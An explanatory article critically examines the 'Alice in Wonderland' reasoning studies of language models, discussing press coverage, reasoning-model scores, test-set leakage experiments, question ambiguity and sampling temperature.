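The heise online article *Reasoning Fail* presented the study as further proof that current AI models are not good at logical thinking. It connected the result to "stochastic parrots", a metaphor for models that only reproduce what they have picked up. Jitsev and his co-authors interpreted the result differently. When GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered correctly, the reasoning it wrote down was usually correct too, and a model could hardly produce all of that by accident. They therefore supposed that the ability to reason was "latently present" but that the models could not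 use it reliably.

The Decoder did report this hypothesis. It also wrongly described GPT-4o, which scored 60%, as the only model above chance. A question that asks for a number has more than two possible answers, so chance is well below 50%, and Claude 3 Opus also scored above it.

The researchers had invited strong headlines by claiming in their subtitle that state-of-the-art models showed a "complete reasoning breakdown". That description fit Command R+ but not GPT-4o, which answered correctly more often than not. They softened the wording to "severe generalization and basic reasoning deficits" in the subtitle of a workshop version, also called *Alice in Wonderland*, at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, and to "generalization deficits" in the journal version of January 2026.

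The argument changed along with the title. In 2024 the main finding was that most models scored badly, and the team gave the fluctuations only a few sentences. By 2026 the fluctuations were the main finding, and the team used controls to rule out simpler causes. The later argument is better because a low average may only mean that a question is hard, but difficulty can't explain why a model solves one version every time and never solves an equivalent one.

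The journal version's conclusion also leaves out two claims from 2024. One was that models without sound basic reasoning are "inherently unsafe", though whether a model is safe depends on what people use it for and whether anyone checks its answers. The other was Jitsev's familiar demand that developers publish the whole training pipeline.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues tested these models mainly on new versions of the problem, in case the old one had got into their training data. In AIW Friends, Alice has male friends and M female friends, who are all friends with one another and have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the male friends has,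 and the answer is again M + 1.

The table compares scores on this question with those on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME24, from an American competition for high-school students, and MATH-500.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |
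| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 10.7% |

The reasoning models clearly did better than conventional ones. On AIW Friends and two harder problems, the largest conventional models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, averaged well below 20%. But the scores of R1 and o1-mini still fluctuated strongly between variations. The 0.3% for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B is odd, since a much smaller model in the same family did better. A model that fails almost every time, whatever the numbers in the problem, may be making one consistent mistake, perhaps in how it reads the question. That is a different weakness from sensitivity to changes in the numbers.

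OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, averaged above 70% on the same three problems. Nezhurina and colleagues list it in their introduction among the models that fluctuate strongly, but in the results they describe its fluctuations as weak. On AIW+, o1-preview was right nearly every time, while o1-mini scored close to zero.

The team then wrote a problem about overlapping circles of colleagues and changed only one number between variations. o1-preview scored below 60% on one variation and above 80% on another. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's swing. With 30 trials per variation, the team's minimum, a 20-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so part of it could be chance.

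The results also complicate the team's view of model size. In 2024 they summed up small models' poor results as "go small, go home", in line with Jitsev's remark the year before that new abilities appear only in very large models. But s1.1-32B, which has less than a twelfth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, beat R1 on AIW Friends. Its developers trained an existing model further on only about 1,000 examples of reasoning. It still depended indirectly on a large model, because R1, which has 671 billion parameters, generated those examples.

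The models that failed were released between 2023 and mid-2025. One of the latest was OpenThoughts3-7B, a small reasoning model from June 2025, which scored 7% on AIW Friends. These results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would answer. The team had already measured improvement, from 48% for GPT-4 on the original question to a nearly perfect score for o1-preview, fifteen months later, on the harder AIW+.

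### Had the models seen the question?

Test-set leakage occurs when benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model's score partly reflects memorization. Jitsev and his co-authors suspect that leakage explains some of the gap between models' high benchmark scores and their failures on the AIW problem, and they offer two pieces of evidence.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after the AIW problem had become public in May. The model solved the original nearly every time, and also a version with Bob in Alice's place. The team then tried AIW Ext, which they had not published when the model came out. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, Bob and his six brothers. The logic is almost the same as in the original, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's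 success rate collapsed.

For the second, the researchers deliberately produced a leak by taking Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never solved the AIW problem, and training it further on examples made from the AIW template, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model then solved most variations of the original problem nearly every time and did well on the Bob version, but still did poorly on AIW Ext. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

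The experiment shows that leakage can produce such a pattern, but not that it did so at Anthropic. A leak of this particular question is less likely because Anthropic would have had only a few weeks to pick it up and train on it. Older riddles about siblings could have had the same effect. Only Anthropic can search the training data to decide between these explanations, which gives Jitsev a concrete example to use in arguing for open data.

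The team's treatment of leakage is also a problem. When a closed model fails, they count it as a deficit in generalisation. When one succeeds, as o1-preview did, they note that they cannot exclude leakage. Both statements are correct, but together they make it hard for any closed model to pass. The researchers appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper and want benchmarks that try to refute claims about a model's abilities, so their own claim should be open to refutation as well. Some evidence counts against a leak in o1-preview's case. AIW+ had been public since June 2024, but o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, failed it.

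Nezhurina and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from templates with changeable numbers, so that there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. Their Llama experiment suggests that this isn't enough, and that someone would have to keep writing new templates. After training on examples from one template, the model could solve problems from that template with different numbers, and only a new template exposed the weakness.

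### Is it a fair question?

The AIW problem assumes that all the siblings share the same parents. The researchers say so in both papers, but they did not tell the models. If Alice's sister is only a half-sister, she might not be related to Alice's brother at all. AIW Friends avoids this ambiguity by stating exactly who is friends with whom, and the models' performance fluctuated there too. The wrong answer in the Jülich press release didn't involve half-siblings either. The question said that Alice had four brothers and one sister, and the model counted Alice herself as the one sister.

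That model also called the question a "classic lateral thinking puzzle". The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that it has "a light quiz style", and a model trained on thousands of riddles may treat it as a trick question. The control questions, which have the same opening, are only partial evidence against this explanation, since they look less like riddles. Still, a model should be about equally likely to treat the question as a trick whether Alice has four brothers and one sister or four sisters and one brother.

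Average scores depended on the instruction, and models generally did better when told to think carefully, but the fluctuations appeared under all three instructions. They may make the underlying differences look bigger than they are, because the team used a low temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature *T*, software raises the probability of each option to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The team used *T* = 0.1, hence a power of ten. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single choice between two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 55% on one variation and 45% on another. At *T* = 0.1 these become 88% and 12%. The researchers report that other settings did not change the main pattern, and someone who uses a model at low temperature does get the large swings.

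Nezhurina and her colleagues call the problem easy for adults and "arguably even children", but they report no tests on people in the main text of either version. Plenty of people would probably say "one" if asked quickly about four brothers and one sister. Once they had worked out the answer properly, though, I would not expect them to fail when the numbers change. That is the comparison that matters here, and it would not have been expensive to run.

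The researchers also looked for a question that models get wrong, and they admit that their variations lack diversity. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim of robust reasoning, but a question chosen this way is a biased sample for judging how often a model will fail at simple tasks in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues had made similar variations of school word problems in 2024, and Nezhurina and colleagues judge that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled these well. They treat this as a shortcoming of the other test, but it could equally mean that the AIW problem was unusually hard for the models of its time.
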